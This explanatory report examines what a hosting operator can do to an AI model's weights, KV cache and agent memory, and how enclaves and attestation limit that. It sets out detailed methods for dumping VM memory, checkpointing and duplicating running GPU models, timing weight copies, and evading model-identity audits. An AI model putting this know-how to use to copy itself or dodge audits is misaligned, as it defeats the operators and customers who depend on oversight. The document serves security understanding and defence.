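# Operator privilege over hosted AI systems: who can read, change, pause or copy a model, and what enclaves and attestation prevent

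## What a hosted model's state is and who has access to it

A hosted AI model is a trained model that runs on servers and answers requests over a network. The company that trained it may own those servers, rent them from a cloud provider, or install the model in a customer's own data center. The operator is whoever runs the physical machines and the software that controls them. Unless something prevents it, the operator can read everything the model is working on, and can change, pause or copy the model. Many users never learn who the operator is. Some contracts include a promise by the operator not to use these powers, and newer hardware features are designed to remove some of them.

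Some AI companies also use "operator" to mean a business that builds an application on a model's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. Such a business does not control the machines that run the model, and it has the same access as any other customer.

### What model state consists of

A model's state is its weights plus everything that builds up while it runs. The weights are the numbers set by training. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The weights are the same for every user and stay fixed until the model's owner releases a new version. Anyone who copies the weights and has the architecture, which is the order and layout of the mathematical operations,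 can run the model on any suitable hardware.

Conversations can also be stored. In its documentation, Microsoft describes the AI models it hosts on Azure as stateless, meaning that the models themselves don't retain prompts or answers. Features that support long exchanges keep the conversation history in a separate data store. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, add more stored data. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* lists stored prompts, outputs and files, and for agents also memory stores, which hold notes that carry over between sessions, and credential vaults, which hold the logins an agent needs for other services. Someone who edits an agent's memory can alter its behavior in the next session without changing the model's weights.

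The short-lived parts are the activations and the KV cache. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer of the network passes to the next. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and must refer back to earlier tokens whenever it produces a new one. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value". The KV cache keeps these lists in memory so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.

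A user's text can be recovered from these numbers, even though they are meaningless to a human reader. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed users' inputs from the KV cache using the model's weights, which the company hosting a model often has. They also point out that services almost always leave the cache unencrypted, since encrypting gigabytes of it would slow every answer. Inputs can be recovered from activations too. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes attackers largely recovering a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. The survey treats this as evidence that depth in the network does not protect privacy.

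Cached data is also becoming less short-lived. According to OpenAI, the in-memory cache for some of its older models typically expires after 5 to 10 minutes without use, while extended retention can keep entries for up to 24 hours. For its newer models, customers can pay for a minimum lifetime of 12 hours, and OpenAI may keep the entries longer. OpenAI says the key and value data it may write to storage is encrypted, but the chip can only reuse that data in decrypted form.

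### The parties and three common arrangements

Four parties have an interest in this state. The model owner trained the model, or fine-tuned it (adapted it with further training), and holds the rights to the weights. The data owner is the user or customer whose prompts, files and outputs pass through the model. The operator runs the machines, and the chip maker designs their processors. One company can fill several of these roles, or invest in a company that fills one. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the chip maker NVIDIA is an investor in the cloud company Lambda, supplies its chips and holds the lease on the Texas data center that Anthropic will use under its agreement with Lambda.

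That agreement is an example of a lab renting a cloud. The lab installs its own software for inference (running a trained model) on another company's machines. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation in AI), in addition to capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company that owns the machines is the operator, and it can be a competitor of the lab. SpaceX develops its own AI models, and so does Google, whose cloud runs part of the inference for OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Buck in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*. The lab must trust the operator with the weights and with its users' data, and the users must trust both companies, although their contract is usually with the lab alone.

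A cloud company can also sell the lab's model through its own API, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does with Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* says that the lab delivers its model, AWS makes a full copy of the lab's software in accounts that AWS owns, and the lab has no access to those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and answers. The operator therefore holds the lab's weights, and the data owner deals with the operator instead of the lab. AWS's *Data retention* says that the model provider, Anthropic, makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS therefore keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its own staff may read them, but Anthropic does not receive them.

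Customers can buy Claude on AWS through Claude Platform on AWS or through Bedrock. Both companies say that Anthropic "operates the stack" for the first and AWS does so for the second. The stack here is the inference service, which Anthropic runs on AWS infrastructure for Claude Platform on AWS, so AWS still has the underlying machines. In their comparison tables, Anthropic names only itself as processor of the inference data and assigns AWS the billing and identity records, while AWS lists both companies as data processors. These entries allocate legal duties but do not establish who has the technical means to look into a server's memory.

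When a lab installs its model on a customer's premises, the customer becomes the operator and the lab, as model owner, becomes the outsider. The lab's most valuable asset then sits on a machine that the customer's administrators control. A hospital that cannot send patient records to a cloud, for example, may run the model in its own server room, which makes it both operator and data owner. Google offers its Gemini models for such sites, in preview as of April 2026. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* warns that the software an operator agrees to host may contain malicious code or try to break out into the rest of the machine. As data owner, the hospital also has to trust that the lab's software does not send its records elsewhere.

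### Layers of privilege

An operator has access to a model because it controls the hardware and software the model runs on. A server runs several layers of software on top of its hardware, and two administrative systems can access the server from outside.

| Layer | What it does | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | The chips, and the built-in software that starts them | Setting the rules for all other software; physical access to memory and wiring |
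| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual machines | Reading, altering, stopping or saving any virtual machine |
| Operating system | Shares memory and processor time among programs | Reading, altering or stopping any program |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and runs the model | Handling weights, prompts and KV cache in readable form |
| Control plane | The administrative interface for a whole fleet of machines | Shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring machines from a distance |
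| Key store | Guards the keys that decrypt stored weights and data | Deciding which machine or person can decrypt them |

A lower layer can normally override a higher one because the higher layer depends on it for resources such as memory and processor time. For example, inference software uses memory addresses that the operating system translates into locations, and on a virtual machine the hypervisor translates them a second time. Whoever maintains the translation can direct another program to the same location and read what is there. The inference software can't reliably detect this, because any check it ran would use memory and processor time that the lower layer provides. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, states the rule, "Security is only as strong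 as the layers below it." A defense against the operator therefore has to begin below the operator's own software, in the chip.

The control plane and the key store provide power over a model in a different way. An administrator using the control plane does not need to log in to the server, because the command travels over the network and the hypervisor carries it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the control plane interface typically remains even where a cloud company has barred its staff from connecting to the virtual machines.

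### Read, change, pause, copy

Control of these layers consists of four powers over model state. Reading means learning its contents, whether weights, prompts or an agent's notes. Changing means altering any part of the state or the software that processes it. Pausing means stopping the model or denying it a machine to run on. Copying means duplicating the state, possibly to run a second instance from it.

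*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the classic goals of computer security as confidentiality, integrity and availability. These correspond to the powers to read, change and pause a model. Confidentiality fails when an outsider reads the model, integrity when an outsider changes it, and availability when the service stops. Copying has no matching goal and needs separate treatment because an operator can copy an encrypted disk without being able to read it. The copy becomes a second working model if a machine holding it can obtain the key.

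Hardware does not protect equally against reading, changing, pausing and copying a model. The Confidential Computing Consortium says current hardware does not address attacks on availability. It also says that products differ on rollback, in which someone restarts a system from an older saved state. NVIDIA acknowledges that an operator can disrupt a protected workload by terminating it or refusing to schedule it.

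### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in a processor and its memory). Encrypting the first two is routine. Microsoft, for instance, encrypts the conversation histories it stores, and web services commonly encrypt the connection between a user and the server.

Neither measure helps while the model computes. A typical step in a neural network multiplies a table of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x* derived from the prompt, giving *y* = *Wx*. The processor needs the true values of both. If *W* and *x* were encrypted in the ordinary way, multiplying them would produce noise that no key could turn back into *y*. Homomorphic encryption is designed to allow such arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet deliver the scale and speed that AI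 inference requires. So the server decrypts the weights and the prompt before it starts, leaving them in memory that the layers below can reach. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also describes the risk that unauthorized people may read or modify data while a cloud service processes it in clear text.

### Promises, access rules and technical barriers

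Three kinds of limit can restrict an operator's access to this readable data, and one is a promise. Microsoft states that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI, whose models it hosts, and that it will not use them to train foundation models without permission. A promise does not change what the operator is able to do, but it gives the customer a claim if the operator breaks it. Records of several disputes show how such promises have held up under pressure.

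An internal access rule goes further by limiting which employees can use the operator's access and under what conditions. Microsoft describes one for the staff who review conversations flagged by its abuse monitoring. They must be authorized employees, work from secured workstations, retrieve items by request number and get a team manager's approval each time. Such a rule gives meaningful protection against curious or careless employees, but much less against the company itself, whose managers grant the approvals and can rewrite the procedure.

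A technical barrier is a mechanism that should block access even when the operator's management wants to allow it. It can overlap with other kinds of protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the example of AWS's Nitro System, server hardware and software that AWS designed to shut out its own staff. AWS also guaranteed this in its service terms, and a third party examined the design, since customers can hardly inspect it themselves.

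The three differ most in how well an outsider can check them. Microsoft lets some customers switch off the storage of their conversations for human review, and those customers can confirm the change by checking that a setting named "ContentLogging" is "false". But Microsoft's own systems report that value, so it gives little assurance to a customer who doubts the operator. Hardware barriers are designed to supply evidence from a source that the operator's software cannot imitate, and they rely on three ideas.

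An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates so that the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator's administrators cannot read or alter its memory. An enclave may hold one program or an entire virtual machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks by the machine's owner economically or logically unviable, rather than impossible.

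A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into an enclave when it starts. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Two parties who compute the same measurement can therefore be confident that they are referring to the same software.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies to a remote party the measurement of the running software and the kind of chip it runs on. Before sending any data or keys, the remote party sends a fresh random challenge, the chip signs the challenge together with the measurement, and the remote party compares the result with what it expected. The signature can be trusted only if the chip maker vouches for the secret key behind it and nobody has extracted that key. A customer who uses attestation to avoid trusting the operator must therefore trust the chip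 maker. With a system like Nitro, the cloud company designs the hardware, so the operator and the chip maker are the same company.

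## What an operator can do on ordinary servers

On a server without an enclave, an operator can read, change, pause and copy a model with standard administrative tools. Data centers need these tools to back up machines, find faults and move work off failing hardware. A cloud company that sells a lab's model through its own API can use them directly, because it has administrator rights in the operating system where the model runs. A company that only rents out virtual machines has to work from the hypervisor underneath.

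### Reading memory, disks and logs

The hypervisor controls where a virtual machine's memory is stored, so it can write all of that memory to a file, and common hypervisors have a command for this. An operator can interpret the file's raw bytes with virtual-machine introspection, in which software on the host uses the known layout of the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine) to list the running programs, find each program's memory and extract text or keys. All of this works without help from the software inside the virtual machine and without notifying it.

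NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the kinds of access that enclaves should stop, which indicates what an operator can do without them. A host administrator can read guest memory, take unencrypted weights off a disk, extract keys from where virtual machines normally store secrets, and attach ordinary debugging tools to the running model.

While a model runs, its weights and KV cache are mostly in GPU memory. GPUs have debugging features that can dump this memory, and counters that measure the chip's activity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both could defeat an enclave unless the chip disables them. On an ordinary GPU, administrators can still use them.

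An operator often has easier ways to get data than reading memory. The weights, conversation histories and agents' notes are also stored on disk. Cloud disks are usually virtual, so the storage system beneath the virtual machine can take a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk's contents at one moment. Encrypting the disk from inside the virtual machine helps little, because the key has to be in the machine's memory while the disk is in use, and the host can search for it there. An operator that runs the inference software can also turn on logging of prompts and answers.

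### Changing weights, prompts and memory

An operator who can write to the disk can replace the weights file, and the inference software will load the new file the next time it starts. The software could compare the file's hash with a known value, but the operator could alter that check as well. Edits to the weights in memory take effect at once and disappear at the next restart.

Changing what the model reads is easier than changing the model. Most services place a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

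An agent's stored memory is equally exposed, since it is usually text in a database. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices might keep a note of the approved bank accounts. Someone with access to the database could add an account to the note, and the agent would then pay it as if it had been approved.

### Pausing

A hypervisor pauses a virtual machine by giving it no more processor time. The machine's state stays in memory, and when the hypervisor resumes the machine, each program continues with its next instruction. A program could detect the gap by checking the time, but on an ordinary virtual machine the hypervisor can adjust the clock. NVIDIA lists cruder methods that work even against enclaves: cutting the power, blocking the network or refusing to start the machine.

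An administrator can also pause only the GPU's part of the work. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documents a command that locks a running program, which the administrator identifies by process number. The program's further calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running code on its GPUs, then wait until someone unlocks the program.

### Copying a running model

An operator can use snapshots of a virtual machine's memory and disk to start a second virtual machine from the same point. Live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to other hardware, also relies on copying the machine's state. The hypervisor copies the memory while the machine runs, recopies whatever has changed in the meantime, and then briefly pauses the machine to transfer the rest. The operator does not have to delete the original afterwards.

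These methods were long of limited use for AI models, because a hypervisor's snapshot usually left out the contents of GPU memory. Checkpointing tools now fill that gap. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* explains how to combine its own utility, cuda-checkpoint, with CRIU, an open-source program that saves and restores running Linux programs. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The utility locks the program's access to CUDA and lets the GPU finish the work it has already received.
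2. It copies the GPU memory into the server's main memory and releases the GPU.
3. CRIU writes the whole program to disk, including the copied GPU data, and ends it.
4. Later, CRIU restores the program, and the utility moves the data back to a GPU.

NVIDIA demonstrates this with a small program that keeps a counter in GPU memory. The counter stood at 101 when the demonstrator froze, saved and killed the program. After the demonstrator restored it, the next request returned 102. The program contained no code for being saved, and the procedure did not require any.

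The first version could not move a program to different GPUs. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, the tool can now do this if the new GPUs have enough memory and are of the same chip type. It also lets the program that requests the checkpoint map the checkpointed program's GPU memory and do the copying itself. The requesting program could presumably change the data before putting it back, as well as copy it.

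The method also works for large models. *CRIUgpu* (2025) reports tests on the training of language models, including LLaMA 3, and on servers with one or several GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100. CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* also covers containers, the packages in which companies commonly deploy inference software. Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* reports that the company used the tool to restore a server for a model with 122 billion parameters (weights) in a few seconds. Doubleword wanted to start models faster, which is a common reason for operators to install such tools.

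### How long a copy takes

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, occupy 140 GB. A 10 Gbit/s network link carries 1.25 GB per second, so copying them takes 112 seconds.

The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units that store keys and values), and that each key or value is a list of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. Every token then needs

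2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the bytes per number. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long book, fills 43 GB.

| What the operator copies | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache of a 2,000-token conversation | 0.66 GB | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| KV cache of a 131,072-token conversation | 43 GB | 34 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
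| Weights, 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 27 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

The model can keep running for most of the copy, since only the cache changes during that time. A server that processes 1,000 tokens per second adds about 0.33 GB of cache per second, roughly a quarter of what the slower link can carry. The copy can therefore catch up, and the model has to pause only while the last portion is copied. If the operator wants just the weights, it can copy them from the disk without accessing the running model. An agent's notes are usually too small to take any noticeable time to copy.

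### What a user can detect from outside

Reading or copying a model does not change its answers, so a test of the answers alone cannot detect a memory dump. Either may slow a reply slightly, but so may other customers' traffic. If the operator pauses the model for long, the user sees a delay or an error message, which does not reveal the cause.

Changes are different because they can alter the model's answers. Most research on detecting them concerns relays, which resell access to other companies' models and can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. A relay doesn't have to run its own machines, but its customers face the same difficulty as a dishonest operator's customers because they see little more than the text that comes back.

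Outsiders can now detect a complete model swap cheaply, provided the provider does not try to evade the test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works because language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favorite answers. The test puts five simple multiple-choice questions to a service 50 times each, then compares the distribution of answers with one collected earlier from a trusted source. For the four models examined most closely, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than 5 US cents per audit. It also raised alarms when the model was the right one but had a different system prompt or other settings, and it could not distinguish these changes from a swap.

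Compression is much harder to detect. Operators often quantize a model to save memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models about 98% of the time.

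Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, did somewhat better with a local copy of the genuine model. For each of 100 prompts, they ranked the service's answer among 100 local answers by how unusual its wording was for the genuine model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. They set the false-alarm rate at 5%. Averaged over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all, the detection rate was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three small models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. For hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safety behavior, it was 86% to 90%.

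A provider can also substitute only part of the traffic. If it sends a share *q* of requests to the substitute, the distribution of answers becomes

*P*(mixed) = (1 − *q*) × *P*(genuine) + *q* × *P*(substitute).

If an operator takes only a fraction *q* of answers from a substitute model, the difference from the genuine model shrinks in proportion to *q*. At *q* = 0.2, the difference is a fifth as large as with full substitution, and a typical statistical test needs about 25 times as many samples to detect it. When Cai and colleagues mixed in 20% of answers from an 8-bit version of the model, an established test detected the mixture no more often than it raised false alarms.

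Swapping the model in the middle of a conversation is harder to detect, because the substitute picks up the style of the earlier answers. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the first four turns and a cheaper model the next four, which cut the bill by 52% to 61%. A text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when the substitute was a DeepSeek model, and from 87% to 54% when it was Claude Haiku 5.5. Tian proposes sending the same conversation history to the official model several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out from the official ones. After four such checks, the test detected 81% of swapped sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest ones.

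Providers who expect a test can prepare for it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, built a test from requests for one-word answers, such as a random number, and argued that a provider could not tell them from ordinary traffic. But Tian found that a simple classifier recognized 98% of the probes in common use while mistaking 1% of real requests for probes, so a provider could answer the probes with the genuine model and everything else with the substitute. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, showed that a provider can also tune a weaker model to pass such identity checks.

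Audits of services in use suggest that mismatches are common. Bruckner cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models did not match the published weights. In Bruckner's own data, 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model diverged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. These figures do not prove intent, because different software, settings or compression can also cause a mismatch. The three resellers were also not a random sample.

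All of these tests need a reference that the auditor trusts, usually the developer's official API. If the operator behind the official API changes a closed model, users can compare it only with its own past behavior. Chauvin and colleagues made that comparison using log probabilities, which show how much probability a model assigns to each possible next token. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training, and it would cost about 14 cents per service per year. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. Two providers they asked about suspected changes declined to give details.

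Even this kind of monitoring would miss an edit to one customer's agent memory, because the model would answer everyone else as before. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined provider, and pointed to enclaves as the strongest remedy.

### Internal access rules

Without enclaves, customers depend mainly on the limits the operator sets on its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such limits as optional. For example, a cloud company can promise not to install its own control programs inside customers' virtual machines, and it can restrict who may use the control plane. Outsiders cannot easily verify either measure.

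Under two-person approval, an employee can open a sensitive system only after a colleague confirms the request, and the software grants access only for a limited time. This could stop a rogue employee acting alone, which is how xAI explained two of the Grok incidents. It would not stop two employees who collude, and management can override it like any internal rule. Customers also have to trust the people who maintain the approval software and those who hold the emergency accounts that many companies keep in case it fails.

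With customer-approved support access, the operator's engineers must ask the customer before they look at the customer's data. The customer can refuse, but only when the request goes through the approval system. An engineer who dumps memory from the hypervisor may never trigger a request, and operators commonly reserve the right to skip approval in emergencies or under legal orders. The customer has to trust that engineers have no other way to reach the data, or that nobody uses it.

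Access logs record who opened what and when, so that an auditor or the customer can object afterwards. They don't block access, though the prospect of discovery may deter staff. Sending each entry to the customer immediately makes it harder for the operator to rewrite the record. But the operator's own software writes the entries, so a customer who receives an empty log cannot tell whether nobody looked or the software left something out.

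## How enclaves and attestation are designed to limit the operator

Access rules and logs depend on the operator because the operator's software enforces the rules and keeps the logs. Enclaves move enforcement into the processor. The chip holds the encryption keys, checks accesses to protected memory and signs a statement about the software it has loaded. The operator's administrators cannot log in to the part of the chip that does this work.

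### From trusted platform modules to confidential virtual machines

An early building block was the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that computer makers have put on motherboards since the early 2000s. It supports measured boot, in which each piece of startup software hashes the next piece before running it. The TPM adds each hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

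new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece).

The final value therefore depends on every piece and their order, and the TPM can sign it so an outsider can verify it. But a TPM does not encrypt the server's main memory, so a host administrator can still read the running model after a correct boot.

Intel SGX, released in 2015, lets a programmer isolate the sensitive part of a program in an enclave. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to complex development, poor compatibility with existing software and slower performance. Memory was also limited. The first versions typically reserved 128 MB for all enclaves on a machine, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB.

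Confidential virtual machines, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect an entire guest operating system and everything that runs on it, so developers can move existing inference software into one without rewriting it. They also suit AI because a GPU needs a driver, which needs an operating system. NVIDIA's design places the driver inside the confidential virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reports that the GPU's confidential mode cannot operate without such a machine.

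The drawback is that the customer has to trust much more software inside the enclave. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, which companies use to manage large numbers of containers. A Kubernetes administrator can use a routine command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and work there with full rights. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the command goes through the virtual machine's own software. Their system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it disables memory dumps in the virtual machine. A simpler precaution is to build the virtual machine without remote login.

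### Encrypting memory and registers

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains AMD's design. The design relies on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon as the main cores. The Secure Processor starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. When a confidential virtual machine launches, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it and loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that connects the chip to the memory modules. The hypervisor has no access to the connection that carries the key.

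Data stays readable inside the cores and their caches. The memory controller encrypts it when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. Each request carries a tag that identifies the virtual machine, and the controller uses the tag to select the key. If the hypervisor dumps a virtual machine's memory, it gets ciphertext instead of the readable data it would get on an ordinary server.

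Registers, the small stores inside a core that hold the values it is working on, need separate protection. A hypervisor constantly interrupts its guests, and each time the processor saves the guest's registers to memory. In the first version of AMD's technology, the saved registers were unencrypted, so a hypervisor could look for secrets in them or change the address of the next instruction. The processor now encrypts them with the guest's key, and SEV-SNP also prevents the hypervisor from overwriting them.

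A guest still needs the hypervisor for network and disk access, so it marks some pages (4 KB blocks of memory) as shared, and its own encryption doesn't cover them. The guest's software should put only what the hypervisor needs into these pages, and it has to encrypt sensitive network traffic and disk data before putting them there.

### The Reverse Map Table

Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from changing which ciphertext the guest receives. The hypervisor still decides which physical page is behind each of the guest's addresses. It could substitute a different page, restore an old copy, map two addresses to the same page or overwrite a page with random bytes. If the customer removes an account from the agent's note of approved bank accounts and the hypervisor restores the old page, the account is approved again, although the hypervisor has never decrypted anything.

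SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at which guest address the page must appear and whether the guest has accepted it. For a server with 1 TB of memory, the table takes up about 4 GB, or 0.4%. The processor consults it whenever the guest uses a private page. Asad and colleagues trace an attempted substitution:

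1. The guest stores its note at address A, which leads to physical page X. The entry for X names this guest and address A, and records that the guest has accepted the page.
2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same guest and the same address. The instruction for assigning a page always clears the acceptance mark.
3. The hypervisor redirects address A to page Y.
4. The guest reads address A. The owner and address in the entry for Y are correct, but the acceptance mark is missing, so the processor raises an exception instead of returning data.
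5. The guest has already accepted a page for address A, so it should conclude that the hypervisor has interfered, and stop.

The guest must not accept a second page for address A at step 5, because the hypervisor could then switch between X and Y at any time. The protection therefore depends partly on a correctly written guest operating system. When the hardware and the guest operating system both work correctly, a guest that reads a private page gets either the data it last wrote there or an exception.

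Intel TDX has the same aims, but whereas AMD lets the hypervisor manage address translation and checks the result, Intel gives the translation of private addresses to the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor must request each change from the module, which keeps its own record of who owns each page. TDX can also store a short check value with each block of memory to detect altered ciphertext, but this doesn't detect an old block restored along with its old check value.

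### Deterministic encryption

Both designs encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AMD's method follows the formula

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *P* is a 16-byte block of data, *E* is encryption with the guest's key, ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and *T* is a number that depends on the physical address. Because *T* differs between addresses, two copies of the same data in different places look unrelated. But *T* does not change over time. If a program writes one value, then another, then the first one again, the original ciphertext returns.

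Someone who can record the ciphertext can learn from these repetitions without decrypting anything. For example, if a program writes each bit of a secret key in turn to the same place, and nothing else in the block changes, the ciphertext takes only two values. Their sequence narrows the key to two possibilities, depending on which value stands for 1.

Encryption can avoid producing the same ciphertext for the same data by including a counter that changes with every write. The memory must then store a counter for each block, and the processor must be able to detect when someone has restored an old one. The first version of SGX detected this with a tree of check values. 1 TB of memory has about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, so a simple version of this scheme with an 8-byte counter per block needs about 137 GB for the counters. The check values take up more space, and a single read may require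 several more to check the tree. More compact counters save space but don't eliminate all the extra reads.

Chip makers accepted deterministic encryption because it needs no stored counters and can cover all of a server's memory at close to full speed. Intel chose it for SGX too. Its server processors from 2021 each support up to 512 GB of enclave memory, but without the integrity tree.

Newer AMD chips reduce the risk with ciphertext hiding, which stops the memory controller from returning a guest's ciphertext to the hypervisor. A guest can require this feature to launch, and its attestation report shows whether it is on. TDX similarly returns zeros when the hypervisor reads a guest's private memory. Neither measure reduces the repetition in the ciphertext, so someone who taps the wires to the memory modules can still record the patterns.

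### Confidential mode on GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects the CPU's memory, but most of a model's computation runs on GPUs. NVIDIA engineers explain in *Communications of the ACM* that the company's graphics chips already had a protected memory region to prevent copying of decoded Hollywood movies. Only the display circuits could send data out of that region. The engineers adapted the idea for general computing, and the Hopper-generation H100 became NVIDIA's first GPU with a full confidential mode. Early access began in July 2023.

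The host switches on the GPU's confidential computing mode, and the GPU then resets and erases its memory. During startup, the GPU sets up firewalls around a protected region that holds the weights, the KV cache and the code the GPU runs. The host cannot read this region. Only certain copying circuits may move data out, and they encrypt it first.

NVIDIA also offers a developer mode, which turns off some protections but runs applications much as confidential mode does. A customer therefore can't assume the data is safe just because an application works. The GPU's attestation report shows which mode is active.

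Data reaches the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, which an operator could tap. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine first agree on a shared secret. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from this secret. To send data, the driver encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, which is memory that both sides can access. The GPU collects the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way.

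This connection avoids the repetition problem of memory encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends count the messages and include the count in the encryption. Identical messages therefore look different once encrypted, and decryption fails if someone resends an old message. The method is practical here because messages arrive in order, so each end needs only a running count for each channel instead of a counter for every memory block.

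Confidential mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and performance counters. Data centers manage servers remotely through a separate small computer on the motherboard, and in confidential mode that computer can get only general information about the GPU's health.

NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs' confidential mode works, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested an H100. They read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, as a hostile host would. In normal mode, about 8% returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, 1,042 positions did, or 0.02%. The firewall evidently works, but NVIDIA has not documented what those remaining registers contain.

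They also examined how data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. The channel for management commands encrypted the contents but not most of the metadata. A host could track when commands ran, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. They reported these findings to NVIDIA. They could not assess the path that CUDA programs use, because that software is closed-source.

### Connections between GPUs

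Large models need several GPUs. Even the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example do not fit in the 80 GB of memory on an H100. GPUs in the same server exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs together, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. The virtual machine must take all eight GPUs in the server, so no other customer shares the connection, but a technician working for the operator could still try to tap it.

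The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU, but NVIDIA now lists up to eight for its B200 and B300 systems. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, which is enough for a model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each but not at 2. For larger models, NVIDIA describes its newer Rubin platform as the first to protect a whole rack of machines as one enclave.

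Some AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how engineers can instead attach such a chip to the enclave on the CPU and treat the chip as an extension of that enclave. The protection then depends on how the server isolates the chip and its connection.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

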